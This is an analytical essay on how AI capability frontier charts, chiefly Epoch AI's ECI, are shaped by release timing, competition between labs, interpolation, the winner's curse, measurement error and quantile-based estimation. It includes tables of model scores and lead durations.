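Epoch AI interpolates because otherwise "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress". The daily maximum always lags by the time since the last release, and more frequent releases shorten that lag.

Suppose a lab's internal models improve by one point a month, starting from a score of 100. The lab releases a model at the start, another after six months and another after a year, then one every month. In the first year, the daily maximum is 100 for six months and 106 for the other six, so it averages 103. In the second year, it rises from 112 to 123 in monthly steps and averages 117.5. The average therefore increases by 14.5 points, although the models improved by only 12 points a year. Interpolating between releases gives yearly averages of 106 and 118, and so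 the correct gain of 12.

On the ECI, the choice affects a single line through the whole period more than a line through the period since o1-mini. These are the slopes of straight lines fitted to the September data, in points per year, up to Claude Fable 5:

| Data | Since GPT-4 | Since o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Daily maximum | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Daily interpolation | 12.7 | 13.9 |

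Giving each day equal weight lowers the slope since GPT-4 by about one point a year, because the year-long plateau then counts in full. Progress since o1-mini has been nearly linear, so the three slopes are within a point of one another. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

Daily data also look more plentiful than they are. The period since GPT-4 has almost 1,200 daily values, but they all come from the same 18 scores. An analyst who treated the days as independent measurements would greatly overstate the certainty of the trend. To test whether its rankings of curves were stable, Epoch AI removed one model at a time from the release data, but removed blocks covering 10% of the series from the daily data.

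### The objection to interpolation

The main objection to interpolation is that it adds ability to the public frontier that nobody could yet use, such as the extra 2.7 points on 16 April 2026. The daily maximum is the right series for measuring what users, businesses or attackers could do with released models on a given date, and its plateaus are real periods without improvement.

Interpolation makes more sense as an estimate of progress inside the labs, where models have their abilities before release. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when OpenAI launched it. But the estimate can be too high or too low. OpenAI had a test version of o3 by 20 December 2024, when the interpolated frontier was at 142.7. If that version was as good as the one released in April, which scored 147.1, the interpolated frontier was more than four points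 below OpenAI's best internal model.

The straight line also spreads each gain evenly over the gap, whether the lab improved steadily or made one late discovery. When consecutive records come from different labs, as with GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the line between them doesn't describe either lab's progress.

Interpolation can't describe the present either, because it requires the next record. In the September data, the interpolated series ends with Claude Fable 5, nine weeks before the last model. An analyst could fill in those weeks only after another model set a record, and the values would depend on that model's score.

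## How the number of competing labs changes the frontier

When labs compete, one holds the record only until another beats it. The height of the steps therefore depends on how many labs are near the frontier and how their release dates are spaced, as well as on how fast each lab improves.

Suppose five equally good labs all improve by 14 points a year, and each releases a model every six months. Each lab's own models then improve in steps of 7 points. If the labs space their releases evenly, a new model comes out every 36.5 days and raises the frontier by 1.4 points. If all five release on the same day, the frontier rises by 7 points twice a year. For *k* labs with a rate of progress *r* and a gap *g* between each lab's releases,

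staggered step = *r* × *g* / *k*

simultaneous step = *r* × *g*

The frontier gains 14 points a year whether the labs stagger their releases or all release together, but staggered releases are better for users. The best public model is then 18 days old on average instead of three months, a difference equal to 2.8 points of progress.

Real release dates are rarely so regular. If each of the five labs starts its six-month cycle on a random day, the average step is still 1.4 points, but the largest step in a cycle averages 3.2 points and the smallest 0.3. The record can therefore rise in very uneven steps even when the labs are identical and each progresses at a constant rate.

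Labs sometimes release models at almost the same time. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In the data behind Epoch AI's July 2026 analysis of leading models, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.85 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.55, both above the previous best of 154.72. The frontier rose once, by 1.1 points. If Anthropic had released its model a week earlier, the frontier would have risen twice, by 0.8 and then 0.3 points.

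The order of releases also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. Lee's ECI scores of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra suggest that Fable 5.1 led for about two days. If Astra had come out first, Fable 5.1 would not have set an ECI record. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 and didn't end its lead.

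### Labs behind the front

A lab that is slightly behind can still set a record if the leaders have not released anything for a while. Suppose it is a time *L* behind them, and the leaders set the last record a time *T* ago. If *T* is longer than *L*, its next model raises the frontier by

*r* × (*T* − *L*)

A lab that trails the leaders sets a record only if the current record has stood for longer than the lab's lag. With five staggered leaders, no record lasts more than 36.5 days, so a lab two months behind never sets one, however often it releases. With a single leader that releases every six months, the same lab can set a record during the last four months of each cycle. If it releases five months after the leader, it raises the frontier by 3.5 points, and the leader adds another 3.5 a month later.

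So the number of labs near the front matters more than the total number. The drift model with Gumbel noise gives a rough way to count them. If each lab releases one model, a lab whose average is *d* points behind the leader's has *e*^(−*d*/*b*) times the leader's chance of producing the best model. If the noise scale *b* is two points, as estimated earlier, a lab two points behind counts as 0.37 of a leader, one five points behind as 0.08, and one ten points behind as less than 0.01.

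This table compares each lab's best model so far, using Epoch AI's September data.

| Date | Leading lab | Second, points behind | Third, points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic, 5.1 | Mistral, 8.2 |
| 30 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 1.2 | Google, 2.8 |
| 31 Dec 2024 | OpenAI | Google, 7.5 | Anthropic, 8.4 |
| 30 Jun 2025 | OpenAI | Google, 1.7 | Anthropic, 4.5 |
| 31 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Google, 2.0 | Anthropic, 5.1 |
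| 30 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 0.8 | Google, 7.9 |

The number of labs near the front went up and down. Three labs were within three points of each other in mid-2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI was 7.5 points ahead.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set records, so leaving out all other developers would not change any step in the record line. Among the others, xAI came closest with Grok 4, which scored 0.6 points below the record in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers have always been at least four months behind the American frontier. No record since GPT-4's has lasted that long.

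The leading labs were close again in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, the closest Google had been to the lead since February. The gap soon widened again. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, five points above the previous high, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

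### How long leads last

GPT-4's 352-day lead and the median of 48 days since then measure how long individual models led. A lab can stay in front for longer by replacing its own model with a better one. Only nine of the 17 changes of leading model also changed the leading lab, so the period contains ten leads by lab.

| Leading lab | Took the lead | Leading models | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
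| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 1 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 1 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 2 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 1 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 2 | 200 |
| Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 1 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 4 | 216 |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 1 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 1 | 65 so far (to 13 August) |

After GPT-4's lead ended, the median completed lead lasted 78 days for a lab and 48 days for a single model. The lead passed from one lab to another nine times, and OpenAI gained or lost it each time. OpenAI led for 80% of the time between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5.

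Some of these leads depend on very small differences in score. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Requiring a margin of at least one point would extend GPT-4's lead to 392 days and raise the later median from 48 days to about 53.

A small change in the other direction would have shortened GPT-4's lead. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.2 points less than GPT-4. If it had scored slightly higher than GPT-4, the lead would have lasted 317 days by Epoch's release date, or 237 days if the model came out in November 2023.

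The latest change in the leading lab is just as fragile. Epoch's July analysis also has 17 leading models after GPT-4, but the last is GPT-5.5 Pro. In that data, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29, so OpenAI still led.

According to The Decoder, GPT-4's long lead could mean that the model was far ahead of its time or that competition has become much fiercer since. The table of gaps supports the first explanation. OpenAI itself took 392 days to beat GPT-4, and nine months after the model's release, the next-best lab was still 5.1 points behind. That gap equals about ten months of progress at the six points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models.

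The evidence for stronger competition is more mixed. Rivals took the lead from OpenAI four times after GPT-4's lead ended, but in almost half of the lead changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. The gap between first and second place was also larger at the end of 2024 than at the end of 2023. Because the public index doesn't score models from before 2023, it can't show whether year-long leads used to be normal. Epoch thinks they were unlikely, based on provisional scores with high uncertainty.

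### The frontier without OpenAI

Deleting a single lab's models and redrawing the frontier shows how much that lab shapes the staircase. OpenAI is the obvious choice because it set 13 of the 18 records. The next table lists the records that remain from Claude 3 Opus onwards, with each model's step on the full frontier for comparison.

| Record without OpenAI | Lab | Release date | ECI | Step | Step on full frontier |
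|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May) | Google | 14 May 2024 | 127.17 | 0.7 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September) | Google | 24 Sep 2024 | 132.69 | 2.7 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Anthropic | 22 Oct 2024 | 134.29 | 1.6 | none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 11 Dec 2024 | 135.16 | 0.9 | none |
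| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.72 | 4.6 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.80 | 2.1 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | Google | 5 Jun 2025 | 145.84 | 1.2 | none |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 Jul 2025 | 146.91 | 1.1 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | 146.93 | 0.02 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
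| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | 154.98 | 1.9 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.93 | 0.9 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May 2026 | 157.73 | 1.8 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Removing OpenAI's models eliminates the two tallest steps on the full frontier, 6.6 points from o1-mini and 6.0 from o1. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full frontier gained 14.6 points in three steps, including those two. Without OpenAI, the frontier makes the same gain in six steps, and the largest is DeepSeek-R1's 4.6 points.

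But other steps get taller. Gemini 3 Pro's step grows from 2.8 points to 6.1, and Claude Fable 5's from 0.8 to 4.8. On the full frontier, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro had already covered part of Gemini 3 Pro's gain, and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5 Pro had covered most of Claude Fable 5's. A rival's models can therefore hide part of another lab's gain, as well as break up a large step.

The frontier is about as uneven without OpenAI as with it. After Claude 3 Opus, both versions rise 36.0 points in 16 steps, an average of 2.2 points per step. The median time between records is 48 days with OpenAI and 46 without. Other labs had enough models just below the frontier to replace every OpenAI record, though on different dates and at lower scores.

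Removing OpenAI's models makes a bigger difference in 2023. The long plateau after GPT-4 becomes a steep climb, from LLaMA-65B at 109.7 points through PaLM 2-L, Claude 2 and Claude Instant to Claude 3 Opus at 126.5. This gain of almost 17 points by other labs appears on the full frontier as a step of 0.3 points.

A lab can also make a large advance without moving the full frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Anthropic's previous best by 7.5 points, the largest gain in that company's series, but o1 had already scored 0.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, but it had come out about a week earlier, so OpenAI's gain produced no step in the full frontier.

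Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, the frontier would have been 2.3 points lower on average without OpenAI's models, which is about two months of progress at the recent pace. Removing only Anthropic's models or only Google's would have lowered it by just 0.1 points on average, because OpenAI usually had a model almost as good.

These calculations only remove points from a chart, but history without OpenAI would have been different. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google released their reasoning models after o1-mini and o1, and might have done so later if OpenAI had not gone first. Labs may also have timed some releases in response to OpenAI's.

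### More entrants, higher maximum

New labs can raise the frontier even if they are no better than the existing ones, because the best of many models tends to beat the best of a few. Suppose each model's score is an independent draw from a fixed normal distribution. The expected best of *n* draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is

∫ *x* × *n* × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the chance that a draw is below *x*. The density of the best score is *n*φΦ^(*n*−1), because any of the *n* models can be the best and the other *n* − 1 must all be below it.

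| Models | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Increasing the number of models from 10 to 50 raises the expected best score from 1.54 to 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, even though the average model is no better. The gains shrink as the field grows, and the next 50 models add only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

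The effect also depends on the upper tail of the noise distribution. With the noise scale of two points used earlier, the standard deviation is about 2.6 points. Having five times as many models then raises the expected best score by 1.8 points if the noise is normal, but by 3.2 points if it follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail.

More entrants can't account for much of the rise in the ECI. Under the Gumbel model, the number of equally good models would have to grow about 1,100-fold each year to raise the frontier by 14 points annually. Epoch's data contain 62 models from 2024 and 60 from 2025, yet the frontier gained 12.4 points in 2025. Releases rose to an annual rate of about 94 by mid-August 2026, but under the Gumbel model, that increase would add less than a point to the frontier.

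A gain from extra entrants is a real improvement in the best available model, except to the extent that random error inflated the winning score. If 50 labs each try a different design and one works unusually well, customers with access to that model benefit just as much as if a single lab had improved its methods.

Having more labs doesn't mean the typical lab has improved. If the number of labs stops growing and their models stay the same, the expected best score in each new batch stops rising.

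### One lab at a time

Looking at only one lab's models removes the effects of rivals but not those of release timing. Anthropic's series is convenient to compare with the industry's because Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 set records for both. Between those two models, Anthropic's frontier rose 36.0 points in 11 steps, averaging 3.3 points per step. The industry's frontier rose by the same amount in 16 steps, averaging 2.2 points. Anthropic's longest plateau was 125 days, compared with 104 for the industry.

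Combining labs can also create a bend in the frontier. Suppose one lab improves by 6 points a year, and another starts 8 points lower but improves by 14 points a year. The second lab catches up after a year, and the frontier's slope then changes from 6 to 14 points a year, although neither lab's rate of improvement has changed. If every lab improves at a constant rate, a change of leader can only make the underlying frontier steeper.

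nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, made a related argument in late 2026. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, on this account, and Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Each lab roughly doubled its pace once, so the later speed-up would not mean that the industry had accelerated twice.

Epoch's September data support the claim that Anthropic didn't speed up in 2024. Anthropic's frontier rose by 12.0 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 13.5 a year to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI's rate far more than doubled, from 2.0 points a year between GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 15.6 after o1-mini. The increase is so large partly because OpenAI took so long to beat GPT-4.

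Anthropic's later speed-up is less certain in the same data. Its rate was 22.4 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, but only 16.4 if the series stops at Claude Opus 4.8, which came 12 days before Fable 5. The newer score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 strengthens the case for a speed-up, because it implies about 22 to 24 points a year since Sonnet 4.5, allowing for a shift of up to three points between versions of the index.

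METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the estimate depends on it.

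In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tracks its own progress with an internal version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that document, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link it to the public index, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the series at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio above 1 means progress sped up.

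The line through Anthropic's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, and the later Claude Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it, so Opus 4.7 didn't raise Anthropic's record. Epoch's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7 sets a company record in that table, and the large step comes two months later with Claude Fable 5. The steps in even a single lab's record therefore depend on which of its models are in the data.

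Labs have begun to publish another kind of single-lab series, based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss is better, so the frontier is a running minimum. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's curve in December 2026, a month after OpenAI published its own. Loss falls over time on both curves. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A loss curve would not show a step that came from better reinforcement learning alone, even if that step was large on the ECI.

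## Errors in the best score, and frontiers estimated from all models

Every score on a frontier chart contains some measurement error. A model would score slightly higher or lower on a different set of questions or on a second run of the same ones. For any one model, luck is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. But the frontier includes only the highest score, and a model is more likely to have the highest score if it was lucky. The best score therefore tends to be too high.

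### The best of two equal models

Suppose two models are equally good, and each would answer 80% of an unlimited supply of questions correctly. On one short test, each has an even chance of scoring 78% or 82%, independently of the other. Four results are equally likely:

| Model A | Model B | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 78% | 82% | 82% |
| 82% | 78% | 82% |
| 82% | 82% | 82% |

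Each model scores 80% on average, but the best score averages 81%. If model B came out after model A, it would set a record by four points in one case out of four, even though it is no better than A.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of two equal models overstates their true ability on average by

σ × √((1 − ρ)/π)

where σ is the standard deviation of each model's error and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. With independent errors this is 0.56σ, which agrees with the value that Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) list in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. The overstatement is smaller if both models answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. With a correlation of 0.75, it is half as large.

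Viakhirev and colleagues measured this effect by running one small language model in eight configurations on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best score was 3.1 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration answered a different eight of the 64 questions, the best score was 18.9 points too high. Much of that difference comes from the shorter tests.

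Real leaderboards have smaller errors, but the gaps between their top models are small too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 entries on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the entries again on each draw, and measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling the average excess down to allow for the smaller draws, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high.

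The best score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real, because the previous leader's score was probably too high as well, so part of the error cancels when the two scores are subtracted. In addition, the estimate of 0.9 points is for the leaders of February 2026, not for each earlier record.

Xu and colleagues tested their correction on 14 benchmarks by picking the top-scoring model on half the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The top model's score was 2.4 points too high on average before the correction and 0.7 points off after it. On the full benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so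 it doesn't help if a model has seen the test questions in training.

### A lucky score lengthens the next plateau

A lucky record stays on the frontier until another model beats it. Suppose a lab releases one model a month, each truly one point better than the last, and only the second model's score contains an error:

| Month | True score | Measured score | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
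| 1 | 151 | 153.5 | 153.5 |
| 2 | 152 | 152 | 153.5 |
| 3 | 153 | 153 | 153.5 |
| 4 | 154 | 154 | 154 |

The models improved at the same rate throughout, but the frontier jumps 3.5 points, stays flat for three months and then rises half a point. This makes steady progress look like a breakthrough followed by a stall.

An unlucky score has a shorter effect. If the second model had scored 148.5 instead, it would not have set a record, and the third would have raised the frontier by two points. After that, the frontier would have matched the true scores again.

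The trend on the ECI rises by 14 points a year, so if luck makes a record score two points too high, the trend takes 52 days to catch up. The average gap between records since GPT-4's long lead has been just as long, so one such error could roughly double a plateau.

Luck has less effect on the long-run trend. If the best score is always about a point too high, the frontier moves up by about a point and its slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the overstatement grows or shrinks, for example because more labs compete or new benchmarks have fewer questions.

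### Small steps on the ECI

Epoch AI's refits on resampled benchmark scores also give a 90% interval for each model. For two of the smallest steps, the intervals are much wider than the step:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 145.34 to 148.51 | – |
| o3-pro | 147.51 | 145.97 to 151.30 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95 to 164.88 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | 0.77 |

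The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are each about six points wide, roughly eight times the step between them. If the errors were normal and independent, and we knew nothing else about the two models, Claude Fable 5 would have a 61% chance of truly being ahead on this index. In Epoch's July data, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead.

Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ, because some of the error is common to both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the scale, so an error in estimating either one stretches or shrinks the whole scale, which moves all models near 162 in the same direction without changing their order. This would help explain why intervals are narrower close to GPT-5. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.63, is only 2.3 points wide.

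If the errors in the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that Claude Fable 5 is ahead rises from 61% to 74%. The correlation can't be calculated from the published intervals, but counting how often Claude Fable 5 scored higher in the 500 refits Epoch AI used for its trend analysis would remove the need to guess it.

Other knowledge can also help. o3-pro is probably at least as good as o3, because it is a Pro version that uses more computing power. A step of 0.45 points is consistent with this but adds little evidence for it.

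Only two of the 17 steps on the frontier, those of o1-mini and o1, put the new record's whole interval above the previous record's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals, so this comparison uses their fixed scores. The total rise is much more certain than most of the individual steps. The bottom of Claude Fable 5's interval is more than ten points above the top of o3's.

These intervals are calculated on the assumption that the statistical model behind the scores is correct, and a different model can change the heights of steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's time horizons from results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, which predicted held-out results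 better and was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equally tall steps on METR's chart.

### Records change when the data do

Updates to the data can shrink a record, or remove it, months after the model's release. The next table compares Epoch AI's earlier data, which end in December 2025, with its data from September 2026.

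| Model | Earlier ECI | Earlier step | Later ECI | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 146.76 | 2.73 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 1.99 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 1.25 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | 0.33 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 3.66 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | not in the data | – | 155.07 | 2.01 |

o3-pro's step was larger than GPT-5's in the earlier data, but in the later data GPT-5's step is more than five times as large as o3-pro's. The total rise from o3 to GPT-5 hardly changed, going from 3.2 points to 2.9, so the revision mainly shifted part of that rise from o3-pro to GPT-5, both OpenAI releases.

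In the earlier data, Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of the standard GPT-5.2 and still held the record at the end of the year. The revision lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.9 points and raised GPT-5.2's by 1.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead by a quarter of a point. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on the same day as GPT-5.2, entered the data with a higher score than either. In the revised data, Gemini 3 Pro therefore held the record for 23 days.

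If luck had inflated most records, their scores should tend to fall as more results come in, but the evidence that they do is weak. Seven records from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro appear in both datasets, excluding GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixes. Four of their scores rose and three fell. The scores of o3-pro and Gemini 3 Pro changed the most, and both fell, but changes to the index could also have caused this.

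### Missing models and best settings

Missing models have the opposite effect from luck. Leaving out a model can only lower the frontier or leave it unchanged, apart from small shifts when Epoch refits the index. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, the frontier at the end of 2025 would be 153.3 instead of 155.1, and the next record, GPT-5.3 Codex, would be a step of 2.9 points instead of 1.2.

A complete set of models could still give a frontier that is too high, because Epoch AI keeps only the highest score on each benchmark when a model has results from several settings. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's best performance, but it also favors lucky runs. If four settings are equally good and have independent errors, the highest of the four scores is about one standard deviation too high on average. The score of a model tested in only one setting doesn't have this upward bias.

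The combined result also may not correspond to any setting that a user can choose, because a model's best mathematics score may come from one setting and its best programming score from another.

Labs can make a similar selection before a model reaches a leaderboard. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high.

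The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena. That leaderboard isn't one of the ECI's benchmarks, but the problem could affect any test that lets labs withhold their lower scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result, including results for private versions.

### Estimating a high quantile from all models

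An analyst can avoid relying on single best scores by using quantile regression on the whole pool, for example to estimate the score that 98% of models fall below (the 0.98 quantile). Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models). Around 5,000 of the results already existed, mostly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of tests on open-weight models, and they tested the rest themselves.

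Their horizontal axis is training compute, not time. For each model, they estimate how many arithmetic operations were used to pretrain its base model. They then fit a curve for the score that 98% of models with that much compute should stay below. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the curve is at 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

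An ordinary fitted line treats points above and below it alike, so it runs through the middle of the cloud. Zhang and colleagues instead use a lopsided penalty, called the pinball loss. Each point of score above the curve costs 49 times as much as a point below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the cloud. If *r* is a model's score minus the height of the curve, and τ is the chosen quantile, the loss is

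loss(*r*) = the larger of τ*r* and (τ − 1)*r*

With τ = 0.98, a model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total loss, and a model one point below adds 0.02. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.98 times the shift for each model above it and increases the loss by 0.02 times the shift for each model below it. These changes balance when 2% of models are above the curve and 98% are below, so minimizing the total loss gives the 0.98 quantile. The size of an outlier hardly matters, because raising the curve slightly reduces the loss by the same amount for a model far above it as for one just above it.

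For the calculation, Zhang and colleagues round off the corner in this formula at *r* = 0:

loss(*r*) = (1/κ) × ln(1 + e^(κ*r*)) + (τ − 1)*r*

The fit uses κ = 50, with scores running from 0 to 1. The curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute, and its formula prevents it from falling as compute increases. Like other smooth fitted curves, it can't show steps.

To check whether the curves hold up over time, they sorted the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and measured the share of models from the next period that stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where too many newer models beat the curve, especially in the earliest comparison. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser extent.

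When the target is 98%, an error of two points can mean that 4% of new models are above the curve, twice as many as intended. An error in the other direction can't exceed two points, because at most 100% of models can be below the curve. The test is still useful, because a constant level for all amounts of compute did worse, with an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

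To check whether missing models would change their results, Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 open-weight models that weren't on the leaderboard. On most benchmarks, even the best of these scored below the curve estimated from the leaderboard's models. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

### Why not fit a curve to the best scores?

A simpler method would be to divide the models into bins by compute and fit a curve to the best score in each bin. Zhang and colleagues object that this curve would reflect differences in the number of models per bin as well as real changes, since more models give a higher maximum on average. A quantile doesn't rise just because a bin contains more models, although an estimate based on only a few models is still noisy.

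Another objection is that one unusual model can determine a bin's best score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Benchmaxx, a small model based on Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. On MATH Level 5, it scored 48% and the next best scored 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but note that such isolated results can come from tuning a model to a benchmark or from test questions leaking into its training data. A curve through the best scores would pass through this model's score, but the model would have little effect on the 0.98 quantile.

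A 98th-percentile curve can also be tested against later data. If it is right, about 2% of comparable new models should score above it. A curve through past maxima doesn't specify what share of new models should exceed it.

Measurement error still raises the high quantiles a little, because it spreads the scores out. If the standard deviation is nine points for true ability and two points for measurement error, the 0.98 quantile of the scores is about 0.5 points too high.

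### Using dates instead of compute

Zhang and colleagues' main curves relate the frontier to compute. To show how it moves over time, an analyst would have to replace compute with release date and choose a new shape for the curve. An S-curve would be a poor fit for the ECI because the ECI has no maximum. A straight line or a flexible curve that can't fall would be easier to justify.

The larger problem is the small number of models. Epoch's data has about 230, so only four or five would be above a 0.98 quantile curve, and each would strongly influence it. Within a single quarter, 2% of the models is less than half a model, so the estimate would be close to the quarter's best score. A 0.90 quantile curve would have about 23 models above it over the whole period, but it would be further from the frontier.

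A quantile also depends on which weak models are in the pool. Of the 50 models from 2023 in Epoch's data, 27 have 14 billion parameters or fewer. With all 50 included, the 0.90 quantile is about 118.2, and five models are above it. Without the 27 small models, the quantile is about 121.1, and only two models are above it. The estimate rises by almost three points even though no strong model has changed. Small models are missing from Epoch's recent data, so a quantile curve by date would rise too fast.

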